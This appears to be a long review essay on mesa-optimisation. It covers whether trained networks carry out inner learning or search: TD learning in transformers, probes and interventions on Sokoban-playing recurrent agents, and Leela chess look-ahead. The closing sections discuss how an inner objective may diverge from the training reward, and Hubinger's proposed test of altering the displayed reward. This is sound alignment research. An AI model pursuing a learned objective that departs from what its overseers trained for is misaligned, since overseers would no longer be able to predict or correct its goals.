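A single linear attention layer is a doubtful case under Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a learned optimiser, which requires both a search and an explicit objective. The layer applies one fixed formula and never revises its answer. Although the formula equals a gradient step, the layer does not compare better weights with worse ones.

Networks with several such layers are better candidates. Gradient descent counts as an optimiser under the definition even though it moves from one solution to the next instead of comparing a list of them, and a network that reduces its fitting error from layer to layer does the same on a small scale. Whether such a network has an explicit objective depends on how strictly one reads the definition. In the hand-built construction, the activations contain the errors that remain on each example, and these errors determine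 the next step. The total squared error is not stored anywhere, but researchers infer it from the form of the updates. In MesaNet the loss is explicit, but only because its designers built it in.

The candidates in all these networks are ways of predicting data. The inner loss measures how well a setting of $\Phi$ fits the items in the context, and does not refer to any state of the world that the network could bring about. The same is true of temporal-difference learning, a method of predicting future reward that researchers have also reported in transformers. A planner could use a fitted model to predict the results of its actions, but it would need another algorithm to generate possible actions and choose among them.

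An inner loss of this kind can still be wrong for a new task. The transformer that treated $(y_1, x_2)$ as an example was minimising a loss suited to its training sequences, and this made its regression answers worse. By a generous reading of the definition, it was a mesa-optimiser with a slightly wrong objective. The mismatch only reduced the accuracy of its predictions, because it selected only a predictor.

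## Which algorithms have been found in agents that learn from reward in context?

A regression network only has to fit the examples it receives. An agent that learns from reward also has to work out which of its actions led to a reward that may arrive many steps later. Reinforcement learning textbooks describe two ways to do this, and researchers have looked for both inside networks with frozen weights.

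Model-free learning keeps an estimate of the reward that each action leads to, and corrects it with experience. The best-known version is Q-learning. When an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, Q-learning computes

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

and adds a fraction $\alpha$ of $\delta$ to $Q(s,a)$. The quantity $\delta$ is the temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between the old estimate and a newer one based on what happened next. Suppose that an agent walks from room A to room B for no reward, and from B to a goal for a reward of 1, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 1$. After the first walk, the step from B has the value 1. The step from A still has the value 0, because B was worth nothing when the agent left A. Only the second walk raises it to 0.9.

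A model-based planner instead stores a map of where each action leads and consults it when choosing an action. After a single walk, a planner in room A can follow the map through B to the goal and immediately calculate the value 0.9. A planner that compares several routes this way runs an internal search in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, whereas a Q-learner only looks up stored values and picks the action with the highest one.

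Researchers know more about what the original RL² agents store, such as the last reward and the volatility of the task, than about how the agents update it. Bandit tasks also make it hard to tell the two candidate algorithms apart, because a bandit has no later states to plan for. Studies of tasks with several steps have mostly used transformers.

### Networks trained to copy a learner

In one family of systems, an inner learning algorithm is no surprise, because people put one into the training data. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) introduced the method. Engineers run an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on many separate tasks and record its whole history on each, from the first clumsy attempts to the last good ones. They then train a transformer to predict every recorded action $a_t$ from the history $h_{t-1}$ before it and the current observation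 $o_t$, by minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\left(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\right),$$

where $n$ counts the tasks. The actions get better as each history goes on, so the network can predict them accurately only if it reproduces the improvement. In a new task, its own actions build up the history, and it improves with its weights frozen. It even needed less data than the algorithm it had copied.

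In *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) applied the method to four simulated robot tasks. Mamba, a recurrent architecture, outperformed a transformer of the same size on all four. To keep the histories short, they trained on only one in every $k$ recorded episodes. This also makes the recorded learner seem to improve faster, which may help explain how a copy can overtake its source. Two of their source algorithms sometimes had sudden drops in performance. Because a copy can also inherit such faults, Beaussant and Mounsif chose the source for each robot partly to avoid them.

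Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning*, object that a copy inherits its source's slow and suboptimal behaviour, so they gave their transformer separate outputs for the values of states and actions. They trained these outputs to be consistent with each other, as in Q-learning. A separately trained model of the environment condenses recent experience into a short prompt. Any value estimates found in this network are there because its designers trained it to produce them.

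Algorithm distillation therefore provides little evidence about whether learning algorithms appear when training doesn't target them. Its base objective rewards imitating a learner, so a network that does well on it has to behave like one. The network may still reach the same actions through different internal steps.

### Temporal-difference learning in the forward pass

In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) gave their networks no learner to imitate. The networks did policy evaluation, which is an easier task than an agent's. They estimated how much reward a fixed policy would collect from a given state onwards, and chose no actions themselves. The context listed transitions, each consisting of a description $\phi_j$ of a state, a description $\phi_{j+1}$ of the next state and a reward $R_{j+1}$.

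They began by setting the weights of a transformer with linear attention by hand, and proved that each layer then carries out one TD update on the whole context:

$$w_{l+1} = w_l + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\left(R_{j+1} + \gamma\, w_l^\top \phi_{j+1} - w_l^\top \phi_j\right)\phi_j.$$

Here $n$ is the number of transitions, and $w_l^\top \phi$ is the estimated value, after $l$ layers, of the state that $\phi$ describes. In the example with two rooms, if each room has its own feature and the step size is large enough, the first layer gives B the value 1 and the second gives A the value 0.9. Information about a reward moves back one state per layer, so with separate features, a three-layer network of this kind could not credit a state four steps from the reward.

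TD learning differs from gradient descent on the squared TD error, though the two look similar. Once B has the value 1, the error on the step from A is 0.9. A TD update reduces this error by raising A's value. Gradient descent, called the residual gradient method in this setting, would also lower B's value, even though it was already correct. Wang, Blaser and colleagues proved that the same network runs the residual gradient method when its weights are set differently, so the network's design does not determine which of the two it will use.

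The experimenters trained three-layer networks on 4,000 random versions of Boyan's chain, a small standard test problem. The outer training algorithm was also TD learning, which trained the networks to estimate values well and could change every weight. The learned weights closely matched the TD construction, up to scaling, and not the residual gradient one. But the TD pattern did not appear when the experimenters kept either the state descriptions or the transition probabilities the same in every task.

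These networks resemble RL² more closely than the copied learners do, because an outer reinforcement-learning algorithm produced an inner one without demonstrations of it. However, the input format helped by pairing the two states of each transition and multiplying the second by $\gamma$, so the network did not have to discover which observations belong together.

In May 2026, the same group published two extensions. One, *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), removed the limit that depth imposes. Its network has a single linear layer, but it writes out intermediate results and reads them back in, as a language model does when it reasons step by step, except that the results are lists of numbers rather than words. With the right weights, each new result is one more TD update. The error shrinks by at least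 a constant factor per step until it reaches a floor that depends on how much experience the context contains.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, replaced linear attention with the softmax attention of standard transformers. With suitable weights, layer $l$ then computes

$$v_{l+1}(s) = v_l(s) + \sum_{k} K(s_{k-1}, s)\,\delta_k,$$

where $\delta_k$ is the TD error on the transition from $s_{k-1}$ to $s_k$. The attention weights $K$ are larger for states that resemble $s$, and each state's value moves by a weighted average of all the errors in the context. If the weights are spread too widely, errors from unrelated states get mixed in. The proof that the values converge requires each state to give more than $(1+\gamma)/2$ of the weight to its own transitions, which is 95% for $\gamma = 0.9$.

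All three papers prove that weights with the desired property exist. The table shows what each adds about training.

| Paper | Proof about training | Result of training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Blaser and colleagues | With one layer, average updates never leave a family of weights that includes TD | 30 runs, all weights free: close match |
| Xie, Chandra and colleagues | TD weights minimise a training loss as the number of steps grows | 10 runs, all weights free: close match |
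| Xie, Chen and colleagues | TD weights minimise a training loss as context and depth grow | 5 runs, some weights fixed: match at the best moment |

None of these proofs shows that training leads to TD. The first applies only if the weights have already entered the family, and it covers only the first step of TD learning. With all values starting at zero, a single layer's update is $\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_j R_{j+1}\phi_j$, which uses immediate rewards and ignores later ones. The other two proofs show that no weights achieve a lower loss than those that implement TD, but other weights might do equally well, and gradient descent might not find any weights that reach this minimum.

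The training runs are better evidence, though only for small networks on variants of one problem. Wang, Blaser and colleagues also report TD in networks with softmax attention and on a pole-balancing task. The 2026 softmax result from Xie, Chen and colleagues is the weakest, because the weights they show come from the point in training where the weights best fitted the construction. Every network in these studies only predicts reward, so none had to use its values to choose an action.

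### Reward signals in a language model

Language models choose actions when a prompt asks them to, and some improve when the prompt also reports the rewards. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for TD errors inside Meta's Llama 3 70B. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rebuild another network's activations from a few active features, in the hope that single features will be easier to interpret than single neurons. They trained a separate autoencoder for each of Llama's 80 blocks of layers on each of three tasks.

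The first task was a version of the two-step task without the random element. Llama chose left or right to enter one of two states, then chose again to receive a reward. Over 30 episodes, the first seven with random choices, Llama did much better than chance, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance. A Q-learning model fitted Llama's choices better than a model based only on immediate rewards.

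Demircan and colleagues then compared the autoencoders' features with the fitted Q-learner's TD errors. The best-matching feature, in block 34, had a correlation of 0.58 with them. This feature jumped when a reward or a transition was unexpected, as a TD error should. When they set it to zero, Llama earned less and its choices became less like a Q-learner's. Setting the feature least correlated with TD errors to zero did not make Llama's choices less like a Q-learner's.

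In the second task, Llama predicted the moves of a Q-learning agent in a five-by-five grid. Its predictions were better when the prompt gave the true rewards than when it gave random ones. The experimenters found features with correlations of at least 0.75, and removing four of these features made Llama's predictions much worse.

In the third task, which involved no reward, Llama read a random walk through 15 named points in three clusters and predicted each next point. TD learning can also estimate which states are likely to follow in the longer run, and the errors from learning these estimates correlated with Llama's features at up to 0.60. A measure of surprise based on counting transitions reached only 0.18. Removing the best-matching feature lowered prediction accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

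The interventions make it likely that Llama uses these features, but it is less certain that it uses them to do TD learning. A correlation of 0.58 accounts for about a third of the variation, and it is the highest among a great many features. Demircan and colleagues did not fit a planning model to Llama's choices in the first task, although a planner would also do well there and would also be affected by unexpected rewards. They acknowledge that they did not trace a circuit that computes the error or applies it to a stored value. Still, the study suggests that signals resembling TD errors can appear in a network trained mainly to predict text.

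### Memories of a maze

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, tested for both textbook candidates in a three-layer transformer that navigates mazes. They trained it to read a record of another agent's exploration and then pick the best action from a given position, called the query state. Each item in the record was one move: a state, an action, the next state and the reward. The states were lists of ten random numbers, drawn afresh for every maze, so the network could not recognise a place it had seen in training.

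One set of mazes was a five-by-five grid without inner walls, with the reward in a different square each time. The other set consisted of trees with up to seven levels and the reward at the end of a branch. At each step, the agent could stay, go back to the parent junction, or take the left or right branch. The agent trained on trees with some branches missing and was tested on the full tree of 127 states.

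In new grids, the transformer did almost as well as possible after the reward had appeared in the record once. Fang and Rajan compared it with two Q-learners, one with a table of values and one with a neural network, which trained on the same record until their values settled. Unsurprisingly, both did worse, because they started from nothing, whereas the transformer had trained on thousands of similar mazes.

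In the trees, this helped the transformer when a state appeared in the record only after the last reward. The tabular Q-learner did badly from such states because no recorded path led from them to the reward. The transformer could still reach the reward, apparently because it had learned that every move can be reversed.

Fang and Rajan also showed the network a roundabout path to the reward in a grid. In over 60% of tests it took the shortest route instead, often through squares that were not in the record. Random choices would have succeeded 2% of the time. Finding an untried short cut might seem to require a search, so it matters how the network did it.

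They first looked for model-free values. A linear decoder could predict a square's value from the network's activations, but it was better at predicting a quantity based on straight-line distance to the goal. For an agent that moves only up, down, left and right, a square's value depends on the number of moves to the goal, so the decoder was probably picking up the network's representation of location. In the trees, decoders could read values accurately only within two or three steps of the reward, so those values could not guide the agent from farther away.

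Fang and Rajan next tested whether the network was planning, which would require it to consult the states between its position and the goal when choosing a move. They measured how strongly each remembered move affected the decision. Moves near the query state and near the goal mattered, while those in between had little or no effect. They then blocked the query's attention to the in-between states, one state and one layer at a time, and the network still chose correctly.

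Their explanation for the grid is that the network works out the direction of the goal and moves that way. The first two layers combine remembered moves into a two-dimensional map. By the second layer, a decoder could recover the query state's coordinates to within one square and the angle from there to the goal. Blocking this layer's attention to memories near the query state or the goal hurt performance, presumably because the network compares the two positions there. If the goal is three squares to the right and two up, the network can move either right or up, whatever route the record contains. This rule produces the short cuts without comparing routes, but only because the grids had no inner walls and all had the same layout.

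In the trees, going back to the parent is the best move in every state except the six junctions on the path from the root to the reward, where the agent has to take the correct branch. The network strongly tended to go back by default. Decoders could predict from the activations for a remembered move whether it lay on that path, first for moves at the two ends and in later layers for those in between. The output did not change when Fang and Rajan let the query in the last layer attend only to memories of its own state, but it got worse when they allowed only memories of that state from off the path. They propose that the network works back from the reward, marks the memories along the path, and when choosing a move only checks whether the current state has a mark.

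Fang and Rajan conclude that neither strategy is standard model-free learning or standard planning. For the trees, this conclusion depends partly on timing, because their tests for planning examined the moment of choice, when the network had already traced the route. A planner could also prepare its route in advance. Still, every junction in a tree has only one parent, so there is only one path to trace back from the reward. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the network searches among candidate routes, either when it traces the route or when it makes a choice.

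The result also comes from a different kind of training than RL². The network was trained on the best action for each query, with experience taken from random walks, so it never had to explore or learn from rewards of its own. It also had no learner to copy, since the training data gave the correct actions without showing how to work them out. Fang and Rajan analysed the best of several trained networks in detail, and found similar patterns of memory use in the trees with a deeper network and with less regular state codes.

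Mazes with loops or inner walls would be a harder test, because moving in the direction of the goal can lead into a dead end, and several routes of different lengths may reach the goal. Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, involves similar choices, and researchers have examined the internal workings of agents that learned to play it from reward.

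## Do trained networks search or plan internally?

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Heading straight for the goal, which was enough in Fang and Rajan's open grids, often fails. Programs written to solve Sokoban generally search through possible sequences of pushes, so the game is a good place to look for learned search. Nobody built the Sokoban networks below as meta-learners, but they provide the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can produce something like a planner.

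### A network that plays better after waiting

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) introduced the DRC ("deep repeating ConvLSTM"), a recurrent network whose memory has the same layout as the game board. Each layer stores a set of numbers for every square and updates them using the numbers at that square and its neighbours, plus a summary of the whole board. The best version, DRC(3,3), has three such layers and runs them three times before each move. It has no built-in simulator of the game or search procedure, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted its weights to increase reward. The trained network nevertheless solved more levels if it saw the opening position several times before it had to move.

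In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3), with 1.29 million parameters, on 900,000 levels with four boxes each. It solved 99.3% of new levels from the same set and 76.6% of levels from a harder "medium" set. Six extra "thinking steps" at the start raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7%. The levels it could solve only with extra steps tended to have longer solutions. Without those steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early in such levels, which could block the way for the other boxes.

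This improvement must come from further computation, because the whole Sokoban board is visible from the start and a thinking step only shows it again. A bandit player, by contrast, improves because every pull gives it new information. The further computation need not be a search. Information mostly travels one square at a time through the layers, so a simple rule might also work better once signals from distant squares have arrived.

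### Plans in the activations

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on a similar DRC(3,3) to find out what the network was computing. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it and, if so, in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square and from which side.

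They scored the probes by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a probe finds most of the actual moves and raises few false alarms. The box probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each direction when given the middle layer's numbers for a single square. A probe given only the contents of the square on the board scored at most 0.31. That is a weak comparison because one square contains little information about the rest of the level, but even probes given a three-by-three patch of the board reached only 0.42.

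When the researchers drew all the predictions on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over the first few steps, routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. Some routes ran into an obstacle and were replaced by detours, and sometimes a box's route switched to another target. Bush and colleagues say this process resembles a parallel bidirectional search. Their description rests on selected examples, though the plans' measured accuracy also rose during thinking steps.

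They then tested whether the agent acts on these plans. They built 200 levels (25 designs, each in eight orientations) in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and it normally took the short one. They then added a probe's direction vectors to the activations, marking the short route as unused and the first square of the long route as part of the plan. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they changed. Random vectors of similar size had this effect in about 30% of cases. A similar change to the route of a box succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors.

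Another experiment used levels in which the obvious first push is a mistake. One box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target blocks the corridor. The agent solved none of these 200 levels when it had to move immediately, but solved most of them when it had thinking steps first. It could also solve them without thinking steps if the researchers wrote either the right first push or the later walk into the corridor into its activations at a suitable layer. Thinking steps seem to help by letting the agent extend its plan to the end of the corridor before it moves.

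Taufeeque and colleagues ran their 2024 tests on difficult standard levels. Their box probe had an F1 of 86.4% and correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. To change a plan, they looked for the smallest change to the activations $h$ that would raise the probe's reading to a chosen level $\alpha$. If $p$ is the probe's weight vector, the new activations are

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p).$$

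The box moved in the new direction in 49.3% of cases. The rate was 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without obviously trapping the box. The probe for the agent's own movements was much less effective, at 7.1% and 20.7% on the same two measures. These low rates are compatible with the high success rates of Bush and colleagues, who used levels where the agent walked a long way without a box. In ordinary play, the plan for the boxes largely determines where the agent goes.

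### Pacing

The network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, and most began within the first five moves. They suspected that the network had learned to circle to gain time to compute. At the start of a cycle, its plan had an F1 of 51%, compared with 68% at comparable moments in other episodes. The plan then improved by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 elsewhere. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start of an episode removed about 75% of the early cycles.

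They also retrained the network with the option to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. As that penalty shrank, the network stood still more often, while the total number of steps spent in cycles or standing still stayed roughly constant. The benefit of cycling therefore seems to outweigh the penalty, at least in most cases. This result does not show that the network represents a need for more time. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle performed poorly, so a rule that delays pushes while the plan is weak could produce the same behaviour.

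### Other networks and larger puzzles

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated parts of the analysis on two other networks. DRC(1,1) has one recurrent layer, which runs once per move. The ResNet is a deep network without memory, so it computes each move from the current board alone.

| | DRC(3,3) | DRC(1,1) | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.29 million | 0.99 million | 3.07 million |
| F1 of the box probe | 86.4% (hard levels) | 72.3% (medium levels) | 84.5% (medium levels) |
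| Plan improves during thinking steps | Yes | Yes | Not possible without memory |
| Early cycles removed by thinking steps | About 75% | About 60% | Cannot pace |

DRC(1,1) had a readable plan that was good for the next few pushes but poor for distant ones. The ResNet's plan reached about as far ahead as that of DRC(3,3) and formed over its early and middle layers. So a network can represent a plan without recurrence, but needs recurrence to keep working on it from one step to the next. The paper calls the ResNet's plan causal, but for this network it shows only that probes can read the plan. Bush and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence from another ResNet, which has 24 blocks. Changing the plan in its first block was very effective at redirecting the agent. They also found plans in a nine-layer DRC that runs each layer only once per move, which makes it close to an ordinary recurrent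 network.

Their attempt to extend the result to another game was less conclusive. In a small version of Pac-Man, probes detected little trace of the agent's whole future path. The probes were better at predicting which squares it would visit in the next 16 steps, but the researchers could not tell exactly what the network was representing.

Larger puzzles test whether the network has learned a procedure or only a set of responses to ten-by-ten boards. The last stage of DRC(3,3) accepts only boards of that size, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with small probes that read the next move from the recurrent layers. The modified network solved 221 of 486 levels no larger than ten by ten, 38 of 203 larger in one dimension, and 64 of 484 larger in both, some of them three to four times the area of its training levels. The levels came from collections made for human players, so size was not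 the only difficulty. The recurrent layers clearly learned something that works on larger boards than those they were trained on, though not reliably. In a simple zigzag corridor, the network succeeded at sizes up to 15 by 15 but failed at larger ones, however long it waited.

### How the weights build a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced the plan to particular parts of the same DRC(3,3). The network's hidden state has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. The researchers inspected them all and identified 59 "path channels". For example, a high value for a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. When the researchers stopped the path channels from carrying information over from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same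 to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 path channels chosen at random.

Rewriting the box channels changed the agent's next action as intended in 86.3% of cases. Some channels hold moves for roughly the next ten steps and others hold later moves, so the network can store two pushes that start from the same square but happen at different times and in different directions.

One set of weights starts the plan from the picture of the board by activating path channels next to boxes and targets. Other weights, called plan extension kernels, then lengthen these route fragments by one square each time a layer runs. If a box is due to move right from one square, a kernel activates "right" on the next square along. Other kernels extend routes backwards from the targets. The weights for continuing straight on are larger than those for turning, so a route usually turns only when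 something is in the way. Together these kernels encode part of the game's rules, namely where a push takes a box, although nobody gave the network a model of the game.

The network can represent two routes for the same box. Suppose the activations for "down" and "right" on the box's square are 0.50 and 0.48, and each update replaces each value with 1.5 times itself minus half the other. (These weights are invented for simplicity.) The gap doubles with every update, so after five updates the values are 0.81 and 0.17. The real network has connections of this kind, with each direction reinforcing itself and suppressing the others. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared at first, but one soon faded. When the researchers set the connections between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

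Walls produce negative activations, which the same kernels carry back along a route. In one 20-by-20 level, the network extended a route backwards from the target, up a corridor and around a turn, until it hit a wall. The negative signal weakened the route as far back as the last junction, where another branch took over and led to the solution. When the researchers forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the network's plan went through the wall. They repeated this intervention on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. It prevented the weakening in 85% of cases in the long-term channels and 49% in the short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

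The mechanism also explains why the network fails on large boards, because activations fade along a long route. After the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the hidden state by 1.2, the network solved zigzags of up to 25 by 25. With a larger factor, the plan could get stuck in a loop while activations elsewhere became chaotic. This repair's success is good evidence that the researchers had understood how routes grow.

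Four more networks trained from different random starting weights also had path channels and plan extension kernels, and most had the same pattern of competing directions. All of them had the same architecture and were trained on the same game, so they provide only limited evidence about convergence.

### Is it a search?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They reported, with low confidence, that DRC(3,3) does not do this. They saw plans change but did not find several plans at the same time, and a probe for the value of each plan showed no recognisable pattern. The number of thinking steps a level required also did not rise with the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm. This last result is weak evidence, because the levels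 that are hard for A* would differ from those that are hard for a parallel search with different rules of thumb.

The later findings weaken this conclusion. To show that a computation is internal search, a researcher has to show that the network represents at least two options for the same decision, together or in turn, that something rates them by where they lead, and that changing the ratings changes the choice. A bandit player that compares running scores would fail this test because it doesn't predict consequences. A network that traces the only path back through a tree would also fail, because it represents only one option.

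DRC(3,3) comes close to passing for the route of a single box. Competing routes appear together in the level with two equally good paths, and one after another in the level with the dead end. Activations depend on whether a route runs into a wall or reaches a target, and altering them at a wall changes which route remains. One could equally describe the network as holding a single rough plan and correcting it until no contradictions remain, but for this part of the task both descriptions refer to the same process, because the rough plan contains the competing fragments and the corrections choose between them.

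To test how the network chooses between paths, Taufeeque and colleagues set up a level with one path of 13 squares and another of 7, and started the network with all but the last two squares of each path already planned. It chose the longer path, whose activation was stronger. When three squares of the longer path and two of the shorter one were left unplanned, it chose the shorter. The network therefore normally prefers short routes only because they connect sooner, not because it compares lengths.

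The network could still be searching despite this. The short maze-solving program mentioned earlier uses breadth-first search, which stops at the first route that reaches the goal, without calculating what any route is worth. That program would also go wrong if someone planted a half-finished detour in its memory. However, Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an objective that the system explicitly represents, so whether the network qualifies depends on how strictly that requirement is read. The path channels contain local signals for and against a move, but nobody has found a total score for a finished solution. The network does output an estimate of future reward, which Taufeeque and colleagues think it gets by counting the active squares in the plan.

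They nevertheless conclude that their network is a mesa-optimiser that acts as an agent, and that this settles whether such systems exist. The claim is reasonable if a mesa-optimiser may search over parts of a plan, using a criterion spread across its activations. It is less convincing for Sokoban as a whole, where much of the difficulty is deciding which box to move first. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot explain how the network switches between boxes, and that small, irrelevant changes to a level sometimes change its plan. In one level from the 2024 study, the agent kept trying to push two boxes onto the same target until time ran out, a plan that a system comparing complete solutions should reject.

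### Chess and mazes

More evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program with a neural network and a hand-written tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search, as it chose a move in a single forward pass. They replaced its activations at individual squares with those from a slightly altered position. In certain positions, its choice depended unusually strongly on the square it would move to after its opponent's reply. They also found attention heads that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. In positions where the network found a single best line, a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

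This is look-ahead in a network that does not run the tree search, but the experiment mostly concerned one line of play, so it gives little evidence about how the network compares alternatives. Bush and colleagues also point out that it did not examine a wider ability to plan. In a 2025 follow-up, *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, Diogo Cruz reported traces of moves up to seven ahead and some evidence that the network considers more than one line. Both effects varied greatly with the position. Look-ahead is also less surprising in Leela than in the DRC, because Leela's network is trained to predict the moves that a tree search selects. As with algorithm distillation, the training data came from the kind of process that researchers later looked for inside the network.

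Mazes are a simpler setting, and some researchers have used maze-solving transformers as small models of a possible mesa-optimiser. Michael Ivanitskiy and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to write out the path through a maze. A linear probe could reconstruct the whole maze from the activations at a single position in the text. A planner would need such a map, but so would other methods. Taufeeque and colleagues note that such work identifies what a network represents, not the algorithm it uses.

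Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) worked out the algorithm of a transformer that finds paths in small binary trees. It starts at the goal and steps back from each node to its parent, so, as in Fang and Rajan's trees, there are no alternatives to choose between. Brandon Knutson and colleagues (2024) found that recurrent networks that could solve larger mazes than those in training still failed when the mazes differed in other ways. Success on bigger puzzles, including the large Sokoban boards, therefore does not prove that a network has learned a generally correct search.

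### What carries over to meta-reinforcement learning

Like an RL² agent, the DRC has a memory, learns from reward alone, and has no built-in planner. The Sokoban results therefore make it harder to argue that an agent can plan only if someone programs it to. They also show that a planning mechanism can appear early in training. In DRC(3,3), the competition between directions was in place after 19 million of 2 billion steps.

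Sokoban's rules never change, and the network had hundreds of millions of training steps in which to learn them. Its plan extension kernels, which are weights, encode the fact that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right. A new level is a new problem, but it doesn't require the network to learn anything about how the game works. A meta-learner in an unfamiliar maze has to discover where its actions lead and store this in its activations before it can use it to compare routes. None of the Sokoban studies tested whether a network can plan with a model that it has just learned.

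The DRC's architecture also suits the game unusually well. Its memory is a grid like the board, and it applies the same weights at every square, so one learned rule for extending a route works everywhere. The memory of Wang and colleagues' bandit player wasn't laid out as a grid, and its tasks didn't involve routes. Training could still produce a planner in a network less suited to its task, but the DRC provides little evidence of how often that happens.

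The experimental method is easier to apply to meta-learning systems than the result. After an RL² agent has explored a maze once, a researcher could show it the same observation several times before its next attempt. If its route improved, the extra computation would have to be the cause, because the agent had received no new information. The researcher could then use probes to look for competing routes, and interventions to test whether the agent chooses between them by where they lead. If the route didn't improve, the result would be harder to interpret, since the agent might complete its planning within a single step, or might never have seen a repeated observation in training.

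## Which objective does the inner learner pursue?

If training produced a planner inside a meta-learning agent, the planner's criterion for choosing among plans would be its mesa-objective, which might differ from the reward used in training. But an agent can also adapt without any such criterion, as the bandit player with a running score does. To identify an agent's objective, researchers have to find out which features of its situation its choices depend on, and whether the network represents any of those features as a goal. Most experiments so far have tested only which features the choices depend on.

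### Reward as an input

In RL², the reward remains one of the network's observations after training. Wang and colleagues define each action as a function of the whole history of the episode,

$$a_t = \pi(x_0, a_0, r_0, \ldots, x_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, x_t),$$

where $x$ stands for the other observations. The rewards have no special status in this list. The network can treat them as a quantity to increase, use them as clues about the task, or ignore them.

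In the bandit with eleven levers, the eleventh lever's reward matters to the network only as a clue to which lever to pull next. When that reward is 0.3, the network pulls lever 3. If an experimenter displayed 0.7 instead, the network would presumably pull lever 7 and earn 1, when it could have earned 5 from lever 3.

Another signal may accompany the reward throughout training and be just as useful. Suppose each training maze has two exits, A and B. One exit gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, and a light flashes whenever the agent leaves by the rewarded exit. An agent that returns to the exit where the light flashed does exactly as well in training as one that returns to the exit where it received the reward. The table shows how an experimenter could tell the two agents apart after training, in a maze where exit A is rewarded.

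| Change to what the agent observes | Exit chosen if choices depend on the displayed reward | Exit chosen if choices depend on the flash |
|---|---|---|
| The reward appears at B instead of A | B | A |
| No reward appears at either exit | No preference | A |
| The light flashes at B instead of A | A | B |

Even a clear result would not show whether the network has a goal. An agent might choose the exit with the displayed reward because it searches for ways to obtain reward, or because it follows a rule of returning to where the last reward appeared.

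### Hubinger's reward test

In 2019, Hubinger proposed an experiment like the one in the first row, in a list of ways to study the objectives of trained networks. Engineers would train an agent with a memory and show it its previous reward at every step. After training, they would alter the displayed reward. If the agent's objective was stored in its weights, it should either keep scoring well on the original reward or score badly on both. If its objective referred to the reward signal, it should score well on the altered reward and badly on the original one.

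He also suggested two agents for comparison. One would never see a reward, and the other would see the reward for each available action before choosing. The second agent could maximise its next reward just by picking the action with the largest one.

The test would reveal little for simple bandits. Suppose one lever wins 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the experimenter displays every win as a loss and every loss as a win. The network then sees levers that appear to win 10% and 90% of the time, an ordinary bandit like those it trained on. Over 100 pulls, the player with the running score would collect about 89.4 displayed wins and 10.6 real ones. By Hubinger's criterion, this player's objective would refer to the reward signal, although it has no represented objective. A frozen agent can't detect that the displayed reward is false unless it also observes something that used to accompany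 the true reward, like the flash.

Nobody appears to have published this exact test on an RL² agent, but several groups have withheld the reward. When Wang and colleagues did so, their bandit player's performance fell to chance. In *Reward Is Enough* (2025), a language model repeatedly attempted a creative-writing task with its earlier attempts and their scores in the prompt, and it did worse when the researchers set all the scores to zero. Fang and Rajan compared their maze transformer's internal maps with and without rewards in the record it read. With rewards, the map sometimes placed the rewarded state farther from the others. All these networks use the information in the reward, but this doesn't identify their objective, because any learner does worse without information it needs.

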